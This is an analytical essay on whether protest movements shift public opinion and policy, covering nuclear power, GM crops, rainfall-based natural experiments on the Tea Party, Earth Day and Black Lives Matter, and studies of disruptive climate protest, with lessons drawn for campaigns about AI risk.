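The early protests against nuclear power don't seem to have turned most Americans against it. In the spring of 1977, about two thousand people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Police arrested 1,414 of them, and the story was national news for days. In a CBS News and *New York Times* poll that July, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants.

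In April 1979, within two weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, only 46 percent of Americans approved of nuclear power. The accident moved opinion before the biggest American marches, which drew tens of thousands of people to Washington that May and around 200,000 to New York in September. After the much worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, approval was down to 34 percent.

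Protesters may still be partly responsible for how far support fell. By 1979 the movement had spent years supplying reporters with critics to call, and some of those critics appeared on television during the reactor emergency. Support also kept falling between the two accidents, and by the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters. The movement could have caused that slow decline, but so could the industry's financial problems. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on more than $2 billion of bonds for two reactors it had never finished.

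Money also explains much of the nuclear industry's decline. American utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The cancellations began well before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose. Protesters added to the delays, which increased the interest utilities paid on half-built reactors, but utilities that no longer needed the electricity had reason to cancel plants even without protests.

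People who fear a technology don't always want to get rid of it. Researchers followed residents near Three Mile Island for three years after the accident. Most expected another accident like it in their lifetimes, but most also thought that nuclear plants should keep running, with better safeguards. Their trust in the government and the utilities kept falling.

Comparing countries makes the movement's influence look even smaller, at least on policy. France had one of Europe's larger anti-nuclear movements in the 1970s. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of a reactor at Creys-Malville, and one died in clashes with the police. France continued with nuclear power, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity by 1990. Italy had a smaller movement, but its voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum a year and a half after Chernobyl, and by 1990 it had closed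 all its reactors. Opposition also rose steeply after Chernobyl in Finland and Greece, where the movements were small.

West Germany fits the activists' account better. In 1975 local farmers, winegrowers and students occupied a building site at Wyhl, and the plant was never finished. The Green Party grew partly out of that movement, entered the national parliament in 1983, and in 2002 helped pass a law to phase out nuclear power. The country's last reactors closed in 2023. But German opponents had ways to influence policy that French opponents lacked. They could hold up construction in the courts, and proportional representation gave a small party seats. In France, the central government and a state-owned utility made the decisions.

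Austria is the best evidence that a movement can turn a country against nuclear power without an accident. In November 1978, months before Three Mile Island, 50.5 percent of Austrian voters rejected opening a reactor that was already built. But the margin was tiny, and the chancellor had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no that was unrelated to nuclear power.

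Changes in the American polls mostly followed the accidents. In a few European countries, protesters turned existing worry into law, and in Austria they may have created some of that worry.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

GM crops are a better test than nuclear power of whether protest changes how people see a risk, because there was never a GM accident like Chernobyl. As far as anyone knows, nobody in Europe had died or fallen ill from eating them. Activists had been questioning their safety since the 1980s, but for years hardly anyone listened. Most Europeans in the mid-1980s didn't know what genetic modification was.

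Opinion then shifted within a few years. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey, measured opposition to GM food in late 1996 and again in late 1999.

| Country | Opposed, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Britain | 33% | 51% |

Campaigners use the term "trigger event" for a shocking, widely reported incident that brings a problem to public attention. Historians usually name three for the European backlash against GM crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. The same year, the first American GM soybeans arrived in European ports. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Mad cow disease and Dolly had nothing to do with GM soybeans, but they made it easy to believe that scientists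 were tampering with nature and that officials would lie about the results.

The dates don't fit the mad cow explanation perfectly. Interviewers conducted the first Eurobarometer survey about seven months after the British announcement, so the 1996 figures should already include any immediate effect. The later rise would have to come from a delayed effect or another cause. Two surveys three years apart can't show whether opinion changed when Dolly appeared or during the much heavier campaigning of 1998 and 1999.

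The protests were small, and no march against GM crops in those years seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. Activists dressed as superheroes took over an office of Monsanto, the American company that sold the soybeans. Others took off their clothes at a world food summit in Rome, and Greenpeace sent boats to meet the soybean ships. But protests like these made good photographs, and coverage of GM food grew quickly and became more hostile.

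The tone of that coverage seems to have mattered more than the amount. Readers of newspapers that dramatized the risks were more opposed to GM food. The amount of coverage alone made little difference, although Kasperson and colleagues had suggested it would. People choose their newspapers, though, so some of these readers may already have been suspicious of GM food.

Policy changed along with opinion. In 1997 several European governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. In March 1998 the British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products, and by spring 1999 the other big chains were doing the same, under pressure from Friends of the Earth and other groups. That June five governments said they would block all new approvals. The EU then approved no new GM crop until 2004.

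Activists also made research more expensive by destroying crops in test fields. They sometimes did this at night and without telling the press, so they weren't trying to persuade anyone. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

Protesters probably caused some of the concern, because someone had to link mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep to GM soybeans. But between a third and a half of people in these three countries were already opposed in 1996, before most of the campaigning. Protesters more clearly succeeded in turning that opposition into decisions by governments and supermarkets. An individual government could ban a crop without waiting for the rest of Europe, a few governments together could block it across Europe, and the Greens were in office in several countries. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost because their customers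 had never noticed any benefit from them.

### The same crops in America

American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996 and met much less resistance, although activists in the country had been suing to stop field trials since the 1980s. In 2000 campaigners had taco shells tested and found a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but sales of GM seed kept growing.

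Americans may not have been much less suspicious than Europeans in the long run. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57 percent of them said that GM foods were generally unsafe. By then, farmers were growing GM crops on more than 70 million hectares in the United States, compared with about 100,000 in the EU. As with AI, many people can think something is dangerous without making it a top issue.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of protest, because too much else differed. Americans trusted their food regulators more, no mad cow scandal had damaged that trust, and American farmers were soon making money from the new seeds. GM food was also already in American kitchens by the time most of the public had heard of it.

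### The campaigns that nobody remembers

Both histories also have a selection problem. People write about nuclear power and GM crops because the campaigns against them seem to have worked. Suppose governments restrict 10 of 100 technologies that draw protests and 8 of 100 that don't. Protest then has at most a slight effect. But a historian who studies only the 10 restricted technologies that drew protests could easily conclude that protest is powerful.

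Protesters might not have caused even the difference between 10 and 8, because activists are more likely to target a technology that people already find frightening. Historians can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without Greenpeace, so researchers who study more recent protests have looked for chance events such as rain.

The campaign against nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, is largely forgotten. In 2003 the ETC Group, which had campaigned against GM seeds under an earlier name, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. The group was experienced, its success with crops was recent, and the hazard was new and invisible, but it got no moratorium and most people never formed a strong opinion. Perhaps this was because there was no trigger event, or because products like stain-resistant trousers are hard to fear. Anyone who thinks the GM campaign had a method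 that others can copy has to explain why some of the same people couldn't repeat its success.

### What writers on AI have taken from these cases

Some supporters of a pause in AI development think GM crops are a closer parallel than nuclear power, because campaigners stopped them in Europe without an accident. They are encouraged that small protests succeeded against rich companies. They also conclude that public opposition to AI could be triggered by something other than a disaster, such as a strike by safety researchers, a wave of layoffs, or a symbolic milestone like the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The AI incidents of 2026 are possible triggers. These supporters also think campaigners should name a villain. Anti-GM activists called Monsanto "Monsatan", while AI protesters often blame competition between companies or countries, which is hard to be angry at.

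The differences between GM crops and AI are at least as striking. Europeans gave up nothing they valued when supermarkets dropped GM soy, but many of them now use AI every week. A country could settle the matter by banning a crop within its borders, whereas an AI company facing a ban can train its systems elsewhere. Boycotts are also less of a threat to companies willing to lose money for years. And in the late 1990s no government thought it would lose its place in the world if its rivals had better crops.

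Critics of the comparison argue that many politicians see AI as more like the railroads, which no ambitious country would have given up because of protests. These critics would rather copy the campaign against ozone-damaging chemicals, in which scientists first agreed on the danger and politicians listened to them. Supporters of protest reply that the ozone campaign had public pressure too. Both are right about the history, since scientists raised the alarm in 1974 and American consumers were giving up aerosol sprays before the government banned most of them.

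### Whether the public was afraid of the wrong things

The critics also object that the two campaigns did harm. In their view, nuclear power and GM crops were mostly safe, and governments learned to restrict useful technologies because voters were afraid of them. An AI movement that copies these campaigns might get rules that block helpful medical software but do nothing about the systems that could kill everyone.

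The evidence largely supports those who say the danger of nuclear power was exaggerated. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, counting both Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, while coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power*, an opinion article, says that Japan's shutdown of its reactors after Fukushima raised energy prices and led to 1,280 deaths from cold over four years. That number comes from a statistical estimate of how many people heated their homes less, so it isn't exact, but it's far higher than the number known to have died from Fukushima's radiation. The US National Academies reviewed the research on GM crops in 2016 and found no good evidence that eating them was riskier than eating ordinary crops.

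This doesn't show that alarmed crowds are usually wrong. Kasperson and colleagues also list hazards that the public took too lightly, such as smoking and driving without a seat belt, which have killed far more people than reactors have. Some of the safety rules that made reactors so safe were a response to public fear, so a low death toll doesn't prove that the fear was pointless.

A protest movement is weaker evidence of danger if movements also form against safe technologies. Suppose they form against 40 percent of technologies that turn out to be very dangerous and 30 percent of those that turn out to be safe. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.33, so someone who thinks there is a 3 percent chance that AI is very dangerous should raise that estimate to about 4 percent on learning that a movement against it exists. If movements form equally often against safe and dangerous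 technologies, the estimate shouldn't change.

Specialists' opinions are a better guide to danger than protests are. In the 1970s most nuclear engineers thought the people marching against nuclear power were wrong, so anyone who trusted the engineers had a good reason to ignore the marches. Someone who trusts AI experts has less reason to dismiss fears of extinction from AI, because the experts in the forecasting study thought it slightly more likely than the college graduates did.

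## Whether protests change opinion: the field evidence

Nobody knows how opinion on nuclear power or GM crops would have changed without the protesters. Most claims that a protest worked have the same problem, because people tend to protest where and when concern is already rising. In April 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in central London for more than a week. The share of Britons who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 17 percent before the protests to 29 percent straight afterwards, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest*. But during the protests, the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary about climate change and the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg spoke in Parliament, so two polls can't show how much of the rise came from each event.

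Comparing places with and without protests doesn't show whether the protests changed opinion. Suppose campaigners march against AI companies in San Francisco but not in Fresno, and a year later San Franciscans are more worried about AI. The march may have happened there because people were already more worried. Even if people in both cities were equally worried at first, worry may have been growing faster in San Francisco because so many people there work in technology. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and education, but not for a trend that nobody measured.

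The ideal test would randomly choose which towns get a protest. Nobody has done this, so some researchers rely on natural experiments, which use a chance event in place of random assignment. In *Do Protests Work?* (2025), Michael Dickens reviewed five natural experiments, most of which use rain as the chance event. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US, a group that organizes protests over AI, and he writes that he would prefer to find that protests work.

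### Using rain as a coin toss

The rainfall method works like this:

1. Choose a protest that took place in many towns on one day, with a date that organizers fixed in advance.
2. Find out which counties had rain that day.
3. Compare rainy counties only with dry counties where rain is usually about as likely at that time of year. Otherwise the comparison would be between places like Seattle and places like Phoenix, which differ in much more than weather.
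4. Check that the rain kept protesters at home.
5. Check that the rainy and dry counties had similar politics before the protest.
6. Compare the two groups months or years later. If the dry counties have moved further toward the protesters' side, the larger crowds there are the likely reason.
7. To get an effect per protester, divide the difference in the outcome by the difference in attendance.

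The last step also assumes that rain matters only by changing how many people come. But rain can make a rally miserable for those who come, or keep photographers away. If it does, the division wrongly attributes those effects to lower turnout. Step 6 doesn't depend on this assumption, so the comparison between rainy and dry counties is more trustworthy than the figure per protester.

A harder problem is that neighboring counties share their weather. Suppose a storm covers 80 counties in Ohio while the state is turning against the protesters' party because a car plant has closed. A researcher who treats the counties as independent will count 80 separate pieces of evidence that rain hurt the protesters, although all 80 come from the same coincidence between the storm and the plant closure.

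Researchers deal with this partly by using statistical methods that allow for counties in the same state moving together. They also run placebo tests, repeating the analysis with rain from hundreds of days without a protest. Storms on those days also covered whole regions, so they produce the same kind of coincidence. If rain on 100 of 500 such days predicts the later election as strongly as rain on the day of the protest, the original result means very little, but if rain on only five of them does, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

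### The Tea Party rallies

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that formed in early 2009 to oppose the government's response to the financial crisis. On April 15 that year, the income tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies across the country. Of the 2,758 counties in the study, 588 had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day.

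The rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008. Rain cut attendance roughly in half, and the movement was still weaker in the rainy counties a year later.

| | Average county | Difference made by a dry day in April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at the 2009 rallies | 0.161% of residents | +0.082 points |
| Attendance at the 2010 rallies | 0.070% of residents | +0.065 points |
| Local Tea Party organizers in 2010 | 0.058% of residents | +0.008 points |
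| Donations to a Tea Party fund in 2010 | 0.8 cents per resident | +0.11 cents |

According to Dickens's tabulation, the Republican share of the vote in the November 2010 congressional elections was 1.55 points higher in the dry counties, and Republicans got 1.04 more votes per 100 residents. Dry weather had brought out only 0.082 more protesters per 100 residents, so each additional protester was associated with about 13 additional Republican votes (1.04 ÷ 0.082), with a plausible range of 4 to 21.

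Even four votes per protester is a large effect. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered mainly because people met there. Many local organizers hadn't known each other before, and they then held regular meetings, raised money and campaigned. The figures for organizers and donations fit this account. Members of Congress also seem to have responded, since those from dry districts later voted slightly more conservatively, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

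The placebo tests support the main result. Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced a combined effect as large as the rally day's. Dickens points out that the findings look a little less certain under these tests than in the original calculations, which probably overstated the precision somewhat because of shared weather.

Madestam and colleagues also argue that their results are hard to reconcile with Lohmann's model, in which a crowd matters because of what it reveals. If rain kept a crowd small, its size doesn't show how many people were angry. If the small crowd had misled politicians at first, the effect should have faded as they learned more, and the researchers found no sign that it did. But the first part of this argument assumes that onlookers allow for the weather. Someone who read in the newspaper that only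 200 people had turned up might not have remembered that it was raining.

### New voters or converts

A party's share of the vote can rise without anybody changing their mind. In a county where each party usually gets 200 votes, a rally might persuade ten conservatives to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. The Republicans would then win by 210 to 200. If the rally instead converted five Democrats, the Republicans would win by 205 to 195. The Republican share is about 51 percent in both cases, but the number of Democratic votes falls only if the rally converts people.

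In counties where the Tea Party rallies had dry weather, Republicans gained votes, but researchers detected no loss of Democratic votes. Dickens concludes that the rallies increased turnout but changed few voters' minds.

Madestam and colleagues disagree, citing an October 2010 survey of Americans' views on the Tea Party and its opinions. The share of respondents who strongly supported the Tea Party was 5.7 percentage points higher in districts where the rallies had been dry than where it had rained, and the share who thought Americans had less freedom than in 2008 was 6.5 points higher.

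These findings are compatible. Someone who always disliked taxes can go from mild to strong support for an anti-tax movement without changing their politics, and people who feel strongly are more likely to vote. On this reading, the rallies increased the issue's salience and people's willingness to act more than they changed beliefs. That might satisfy an anti-AI campaigner, because many Americans already tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few act on it.

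### Earth Day, up to 23 years later

On April 22, 1970, between 20 and 25 million Americans, about a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day. The day was not widely celebrated again until 1990. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) tests whether the 1970 event had a lasting effect on opinion, using a national survey that asked people between 1977 and 1993 whether the country was spending too little, too much, or about the right amount on the environment.

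People who had been under 20 on Earth Day were more opposed to environmental spending if they lived where it rained unusually heavily that day. The effect was modest, with an extra 4 millimeters of rain raising opposition by about 0.08 standard deviations. The researchers compared the effect of each millimeter to that of being about a year older. Rain on the days before and after Earth Day generally made no difference. In placebo tests on 500 other April days, only about 12 produced as strong a pattern.

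Across all ages, the effect disappeared once Hungerman and Moorthy controlled for more characteristics of each community. More than a third of the placebo days showed an effect as strong as Earth Day's. So either Earth Day had a lasting effect only on young people, or it changed older people equally in wet and dry places, for example through television. The method can't detect a change that was the same in both.

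The evidence for step 4, that rain kept people away, is thin. It comes mainly from a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, only 48 of whom remembered joining a demonstration in 1970. In most but not all versions of the analysis, people from rainy places were less likely to remember joining one.

The study also found that in places with 10 more millimeters of rain on Earth Day, the share of babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s was about 0.3 percentage points higher, when the usual rate was only around 1 percent. Cleaner neighborhoods may well have healthier babies, but it is hard to believe that a few rained-out events in 1970 raised the rate by roughly a third. Dickens calculates a likelihood ratio of 55,000 for this result. The placebo tests support it less strongly, because rain on about six of 503 other days predicted birth defects just as well. If a result this implausible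 can pass the tests, the result for attitudes could also be a fluke.

Earth Day also wasn't mainly a display of alarm. Many schools closed so that students could pick up litter, and others planted trees or held teach-ins. In Albion, Michigan, a geology student named Walt Pomeroy led residents in cleaning up a stretch of river, and later made his career in environmental groups. He might have done so without Earth Day, which is why the rain is useful. But if the effect is real, it shows how taking part can affect a teenager, and watching a march may affect a bystander very differently.

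### Climate protests in Germany

Brehm and Gruhl (2024) measured worry, which is closer to what we might expect a frightened crowd to change. According to Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate protests, they found that in the 14 days after a protest, Germans were 1.2 percent more likely to say they were concerned about climate change. The increase came from people moving from "not concerned" to "concerned", so the protests reached some people who didn't already agree. Major heat waves and dry spells had a smaller effect, between 0.5 and 0.8 percent.

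An increase of that size means roughly ten people in every thousand gave a different answer. A protest had a slightly larger effect than a heat wave, which is a useful comparison because a heat wave is direct experience of the problem. But two weeks is a short time, and some of the ten may have answered differently only because the subject was on their minds when the interviewer called.

Estimates for voting in Europe are also small. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* describes a two-year study of climate protests in Britain, Sweden and Germany that the research group Social Change Lab carried out in 2025. The protests were associated with an increase of 0.19 to 0.79 percentage points in the share of people intending to vote for a pro-climate party. The political scientist António Valentim found a larger effect in German districts where Fridays for Future, the school strike movement,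 had marched. According to Climate Emergency Fund, the marches added about 2 percent to the Green Party's share of the vote in 2021, and each further march added about half a percent. Young people are more likely to organize such marches where support for the Greens is already rising, so the reliability of these estimates depends on how well the researchers adjusted for that.

### Fourteen waves of American protest

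All of these studies examine protests that someone had a reason to choose. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) tried to avoid this by looking at every large wave for which they had survey data. They searched a database of about 110,000 American protests between January 2017 and May 2022 for sudden jumps in the number of protests on a topic, and found 14. These included four Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, a climate strike and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. All 14 waves leaned left.

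They tracked Twitter posts, Google searches and three large surveys, one of which interviewed about a thousand Americans a day for a year and a half. They made three comparisons, each with a different weakness.

- They compared the whole country before and after each wave began. This includes the effect of whatever set off the wave, such as a school shooting.
- They repeated this for waves that organizers had planned months ahead, such as the Women's Marches, where no event on the day could explain a change. But these waves were smaller, with about 600 protests each on average compared with 1,800 for the others.
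- They compared counties that had a protest with counties that didn't. This misses anything that affects both equally. If a march on the evening news worries Kansas as much as California, the comparison will show no effect.

Twitter posts about the protesters' issue rose sharply on the first day of the protests and returned to normal after about ten days.

The effect on what people considered important was weaker. In Gallup's monthly survey, more people named the protesters' issue among the country's most important problems in the month after a wave began, and the increase faded over three or four months. For waves that organizers had planned in advance, the increase was a third as large and gone after a month. Counties with protests did not differ reliably from counties without them. So the events that triggered the other waves may have done more than the protests to make people consider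 the issue important, although the planned waves were also smaller, which might explain some of the difference.

Opinions about policy hardly changed. Gethin and Pons compared counties and could rule out an average shift of more than 1 percentage point toward or away from the protesters' views. After the 2019 climate strike, slightly more Americans had an opinion on environmental questions, but those opinions were, if anything, a little less favorable to the strikers. The revised version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, also examines election results and politicians' behavior, and finds minimal effects on both.

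### The exception in 2020

The one clear exception came after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on May 25, 2020. Views on racial issues became about 4 percentage points more liberal across the country, and the share of Americans who would consider voting for Donald Trump fell by 2 or 3 points.

Gethin and Pons suggest that the 2020 Floyd protests stood out because of how intensely the media covered them. Crowd size can't explain the difference. More than 4 million people joined the first Women's March in January 2017. That march, the 2018 Women's March and the March for Our Lives were all larger than the Floyd protests by the database's count, but none of them had a consistent effect on opinion.

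It's also possible that the protests weren't the cause, since millions of people had watched a video of a man dying under a policeman's knee. Counties with protests moved only 1 or 2 points further than other counties, and this difference was no longer reliable once Gethin and Pons accounted for differences in politics, race and education. We would expect this result if Americans everywhere were reacting to the video, but also if they were all reacting to the same protests on television.

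*Weather to protest*, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, used rain to isolate the effect of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. It found that the protests raised the Democratic share of that year's presidential vote by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in the counties where they took place (King's College London, *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*, 2025). It also found evidence that attitudes to racial inequality changed, after a short-lived conservative backlash (Dolan, *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*, 2026).

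Dickens doesn't trust the rainfall part of this study, even though it favored his own side, because it failed its placebo tests. Rain in the two weeks from April 29, before Floyd's death and the protests, predicted the election nearly as well as rain during the protests. Six of the nine placebo periods gave a statistically significant result, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Klein Teeselink and Melios reply that a wet spring often leads into a wet June, so April rain may stand in for June rain. That could be right, but it would be more convincing if the earlier periods had shown a much weaker effect. They also compared counties without using rain, and that comparison doesn't depend on the placebo tests.

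### Pooling the studies

Dickens averaged the results of the natural experiments he trusted. For nonviolent protests, the average effect on vote share was 1.59 points (standard error 0.48), so the true average probably lies between about 0.7 and 2.5 points. The average effect on how favorably people view the protesters' cause was 2.68 points (standard error 2.32). The plausible range is about −2 to 7 points, so this effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

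The result for vote share is less solid than it looks because it rests on only three studies. These are the Tea Party study, a study of Earth Day, and a study of the 2017 Women's March by Larreboure and González. Dickens had no vote data for Earth Day and used answers about environmental spending instead. The Women's March study found that places with bigger marches later gave more of their votes to women. Rain didn't predict attendance at the march, so Larreboure and González used an algorithm to find a combination of weather measures that did. Such a search can be legitimate, but it raises the risk of finding a pattern by chance.

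The average for favorability comes from just two studies with very different results. Support for the Tea Party rose by 5.7 points, while the Earth Day figure for people of all ages was 0.9 points.

Dickens also considered publication bias, the tendency of journals to print studies that find an effect and of researchers to abandon those that don't. He supposed that for every published study there was an equally precise unpublished one that found no effect. The effect on vote share then fell by half, to 0.80 points, and was barely distinguishable from zero. He still puts the chance that protests work in at least some circumstances at 90 percent.

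Dickens's averages don't include Gethin and Pons. This makes some sense, because comparing counties with and without protests isn't a natural experiment. But Gethin and Pons chose their 14 waves without regard to the results, so their work is close to the missing studies that Dickens had to imagine. If it deserves much weight, the average protest probably changes opinion less than his figures suggest.

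There is also laboratory evidence. Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 studies, 14 of them experiments, in which people typically read about a protest and then said how much they supported the cause. Participants were more supportive when the protesters were nonviolent. The average difference was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in dissertations and conference papers. This gap suggests some publication bias, but it disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences in the kinds of protest.

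These experiments mostly compare peaceful protesters with violent ones. They are good evidence that people prefer peaceful protest to violence, but they don't show that a peaceful march persuades people more than no march would. Peaceful protest can also put people off. Animal Charity Evaluators describes an experiment in Britain and Australia in which people who read about a vegan protest thought worse of vegans than people who read about an unrelated protest, whether or not the vegan protest was disruptive.

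### How the studies could all be right

The Tea Party study and Gethin and Pons seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. The Tea Party rallies had their clearest effects on who organized, gave money and voted. If a rally turns one resident in 10,000 into an organizer, a survey the following month will miss the effect, because that person probably won't be in the sample and won't yet have contacted the neighbors they will later recruit.

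The results also conflict less than they seem to. In their county comparison, Gethin and Pons could rule out a change of more than 3 points in support for Trump in any given month, so they could have missed an effect as large as the Tea Party's 1.55 points. The conflict is greater for opinions, where the Tea Party estimate of 5.7 points is well above Gethin and Pons's limit of 1 point. But that estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the true effect could be as small as 1 point. The European estimates of less than 1 point for voting intentions don't conflict with either study.

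The timing of the surveys explains less of the difference between Gethin and Pons's results and the Earth Day findings than it seems to. Earth Day's effects appeared years later, but Gethin and Pons could follow opinions for up to three years in four of the 14 waves, and they found no delayed shift toward the protesters. The Earth Day effect was also confined to people who had been children or teenagers at the time, so surveys of adults would miss it until those children grew up.

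Novelty may matter more. The 2009 rallies were the first large event of the Tea Party movement, and Earth Day was the first mass demonstration of its kind. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump, guns and abortion long before the protests of 2017 to 2022, and the later Women's Marches repeated an earlier one. If so, protests about AI could have a larger effect than most of the 14 waves, because the issue is new and fewer people have a settled view. The main evidence against this explanation is Black Lives Matter, which was already seven years old in 2020 and campaigned on one of the oldest issues in American politics.

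Publication bias could produce the same contradiction even if protests almost never changed opinion. Suppose 14 teams had each studied one of the 14 waves, and journals had published only the studies that found a clear change in opinion. Readers would have seen a single paper, about Black Lives Matter, and concluded that mass protest changes public opinion. The Black Lives Matter protests accounted for less than a quarter of the protests in the database and 13 percent of the participants.

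The best-supported way protests work may be hard for AI campaigners to use. A conservative who went home angry from a Tea Party rally could vote Republican the next year, and the new local groups had candidates to work for. The natural experiments in Dickens's review all concern large, nationwide American protests, and nearly all of them helped one party or one kind of candidate. Americans who worry about AI don't have an obvious party to vote for. They could get one if concern continues to divide liberals from conservatives, but campaigners would then need to persuade lawmakers whose voters saw AI risk as the other party's issue.

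## When disruption and violence turn people away

Lawful marches are easy to ignore, and some campaigners break the law partly to get noticed. In October 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas licenses, threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. A video of the protest got almost 50 million views on Twitter, according to Social Change Lab.

Most Americans dislike the tactics that get this much attention. In a YouGov survey of 1,140 U.S. adult citizens, conducted from April 30 to May 5, 2026, 82 percent called attending a march or rally acceptable, while 78 percent called blocking traffic unacceptable and 83 percent said the same of defacing property. Protests that use such unpopular tactics might backfire by lowering support for their own cause, so campaigners may have to choose between attention and sympathy.

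### The activist's dilemma

In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested this with six experiments and, according to the psychology site Psyciencia, 3,399 participants in all. Participants learned about either a moderate protest or an extreme one, which the researchers defined as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both. The protests were for left-wing and right-wing causes, including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion.

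In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its members used extreme tactics, and in five they also supported the cause less. Participants' own politics made little difference. Liberals thought worse of demonstrators who blocked cars full of Trump supporters on their way to a campaign event, and conservatives thought worse of activists who blocked the entrance to an abortion clinic, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Extreme protests against Trump even made participants more willing to support him, Feinberg says in *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020).

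In one experiment from an earlier version of the research, participants read about a fictional animal rights group whose members either marched peacefully or broke the law, for example by breaking into an animal testing facility. The average ratings below, where a higher number means more, give some idea of the size of the effect.

| Protest | Identification with the group | Support for the group |
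|---|---|---|
| Peaceful march | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| Extreme | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Highly extreme | 2.28 | 2.62 |

The researchers think that people judge extreme tactics to be immoral, so they feel less emotional connection to the protesters, stop seeing them as people like themselves, and withdraw their support. The data in the table mostly fit this account, but identification with the protesters kept falling as the protest became more extreme, while support fell once and then stopped falling. People may also stop identifying with a group because they no longer support it.

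Activists don't seem to expect this reaction. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they thought such tactics would win the public over.

The animal rights experiment compared extreme protests with a peaceful march, so it can't show whether an extreme protest is worse than no protest. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with 8,001 French participants, included a control group. Some participants learned about a peaceful march, and others about activists who occupied an office building, blocked public transportation or damaged infrastructure. Participants who learned about the extreme protests supported the activists less than the control group did, were less willing to join the climate movement and were less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.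 These drops were larger when the protest was more extreme.

### What attention buys

These experiments leave out the main reason for disruptive protest, which is to get attention. The researchers made sure every participant heard about the protest they were assigned, but outside the laboratory, most people would never hear about the peaceful march.

If a protest puts people off, the more people hear about it, the more support the cause loses. Suppose a march and a blockade take place in a country of a million adults. One percent of them hear about the march, and 5 percent of those come to support the cause, a gain of 500 people. Sixty percent hear about the blockade, and 1 percent of those stop supporting the cause, a loss of 6,000.

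But the blockade can do more to raise the issue's salience, because more people hear about it. Suppose 2 percent of the people who hear about either protest start to name the issue as one of the country's biggest problems. The march then adds 200 people and the blockade adds 12,000. So a blockade that would be a mistake for campaigners who need to persuade people can still help campaigners whose supporters are focused on other issues.

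In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt reports early results from a test of real news coverage. She and her colleagues collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years and drew 100 at random, favoring those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 people who hadn't.

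Among people who had read an article, the share who named the environment as one of the country's top problems was 13 percentage points above the baseline of 13 percent. Support for three environmental policies was 3 points above its baseline of 47 percent. The share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5 points below its baseline of 54 percent. Concern about climate change was not measurably different.

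The large effect on salience isn't surprising, since these people had just been reading about the environment, and it may not have lasted until the next day. The small rise in policy support is more interesting, because the French experiment found a fall. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, suggest a reason for conflicting results like these. Laboratory studies often use invented groups, so they measure people's first reaction, which may be mostly annoyance. By 2025 British readers had had years to get used to Just Stop Oil. If this explanation is right, newer groups should expect a reaction closer to the French one.

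### Disliking the protesters but not the cause

Readers in Vandeweerdt's study moved slightly toward the protesters' policies and away from identifying as environmentalists. Defenders of disruption often say the gain in policy support is worth the loss. When someone says, "I agree with the cause, but I can't stand their methods," the defenders reply that only the first half matters. But this person may have agreed with the cause before the protest, and may agree with it a little less now. To find out, researchers need to know what people thought beforehand.

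Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov polls before and during Just Stop Oil's first big campaign, in April 2022, when activists blockaded refineries and oil depots. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* reports three surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken on March 29, April 9 and April 19. By the last survey, 56 percent opposed the protests and 18 percent supported them. But support for the group's goals, such as ending new oil and gas licenses, went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. The interviewers didn't say that these were Just Stop Oil's goals, so people could approve of them without seeming to approve of the group.

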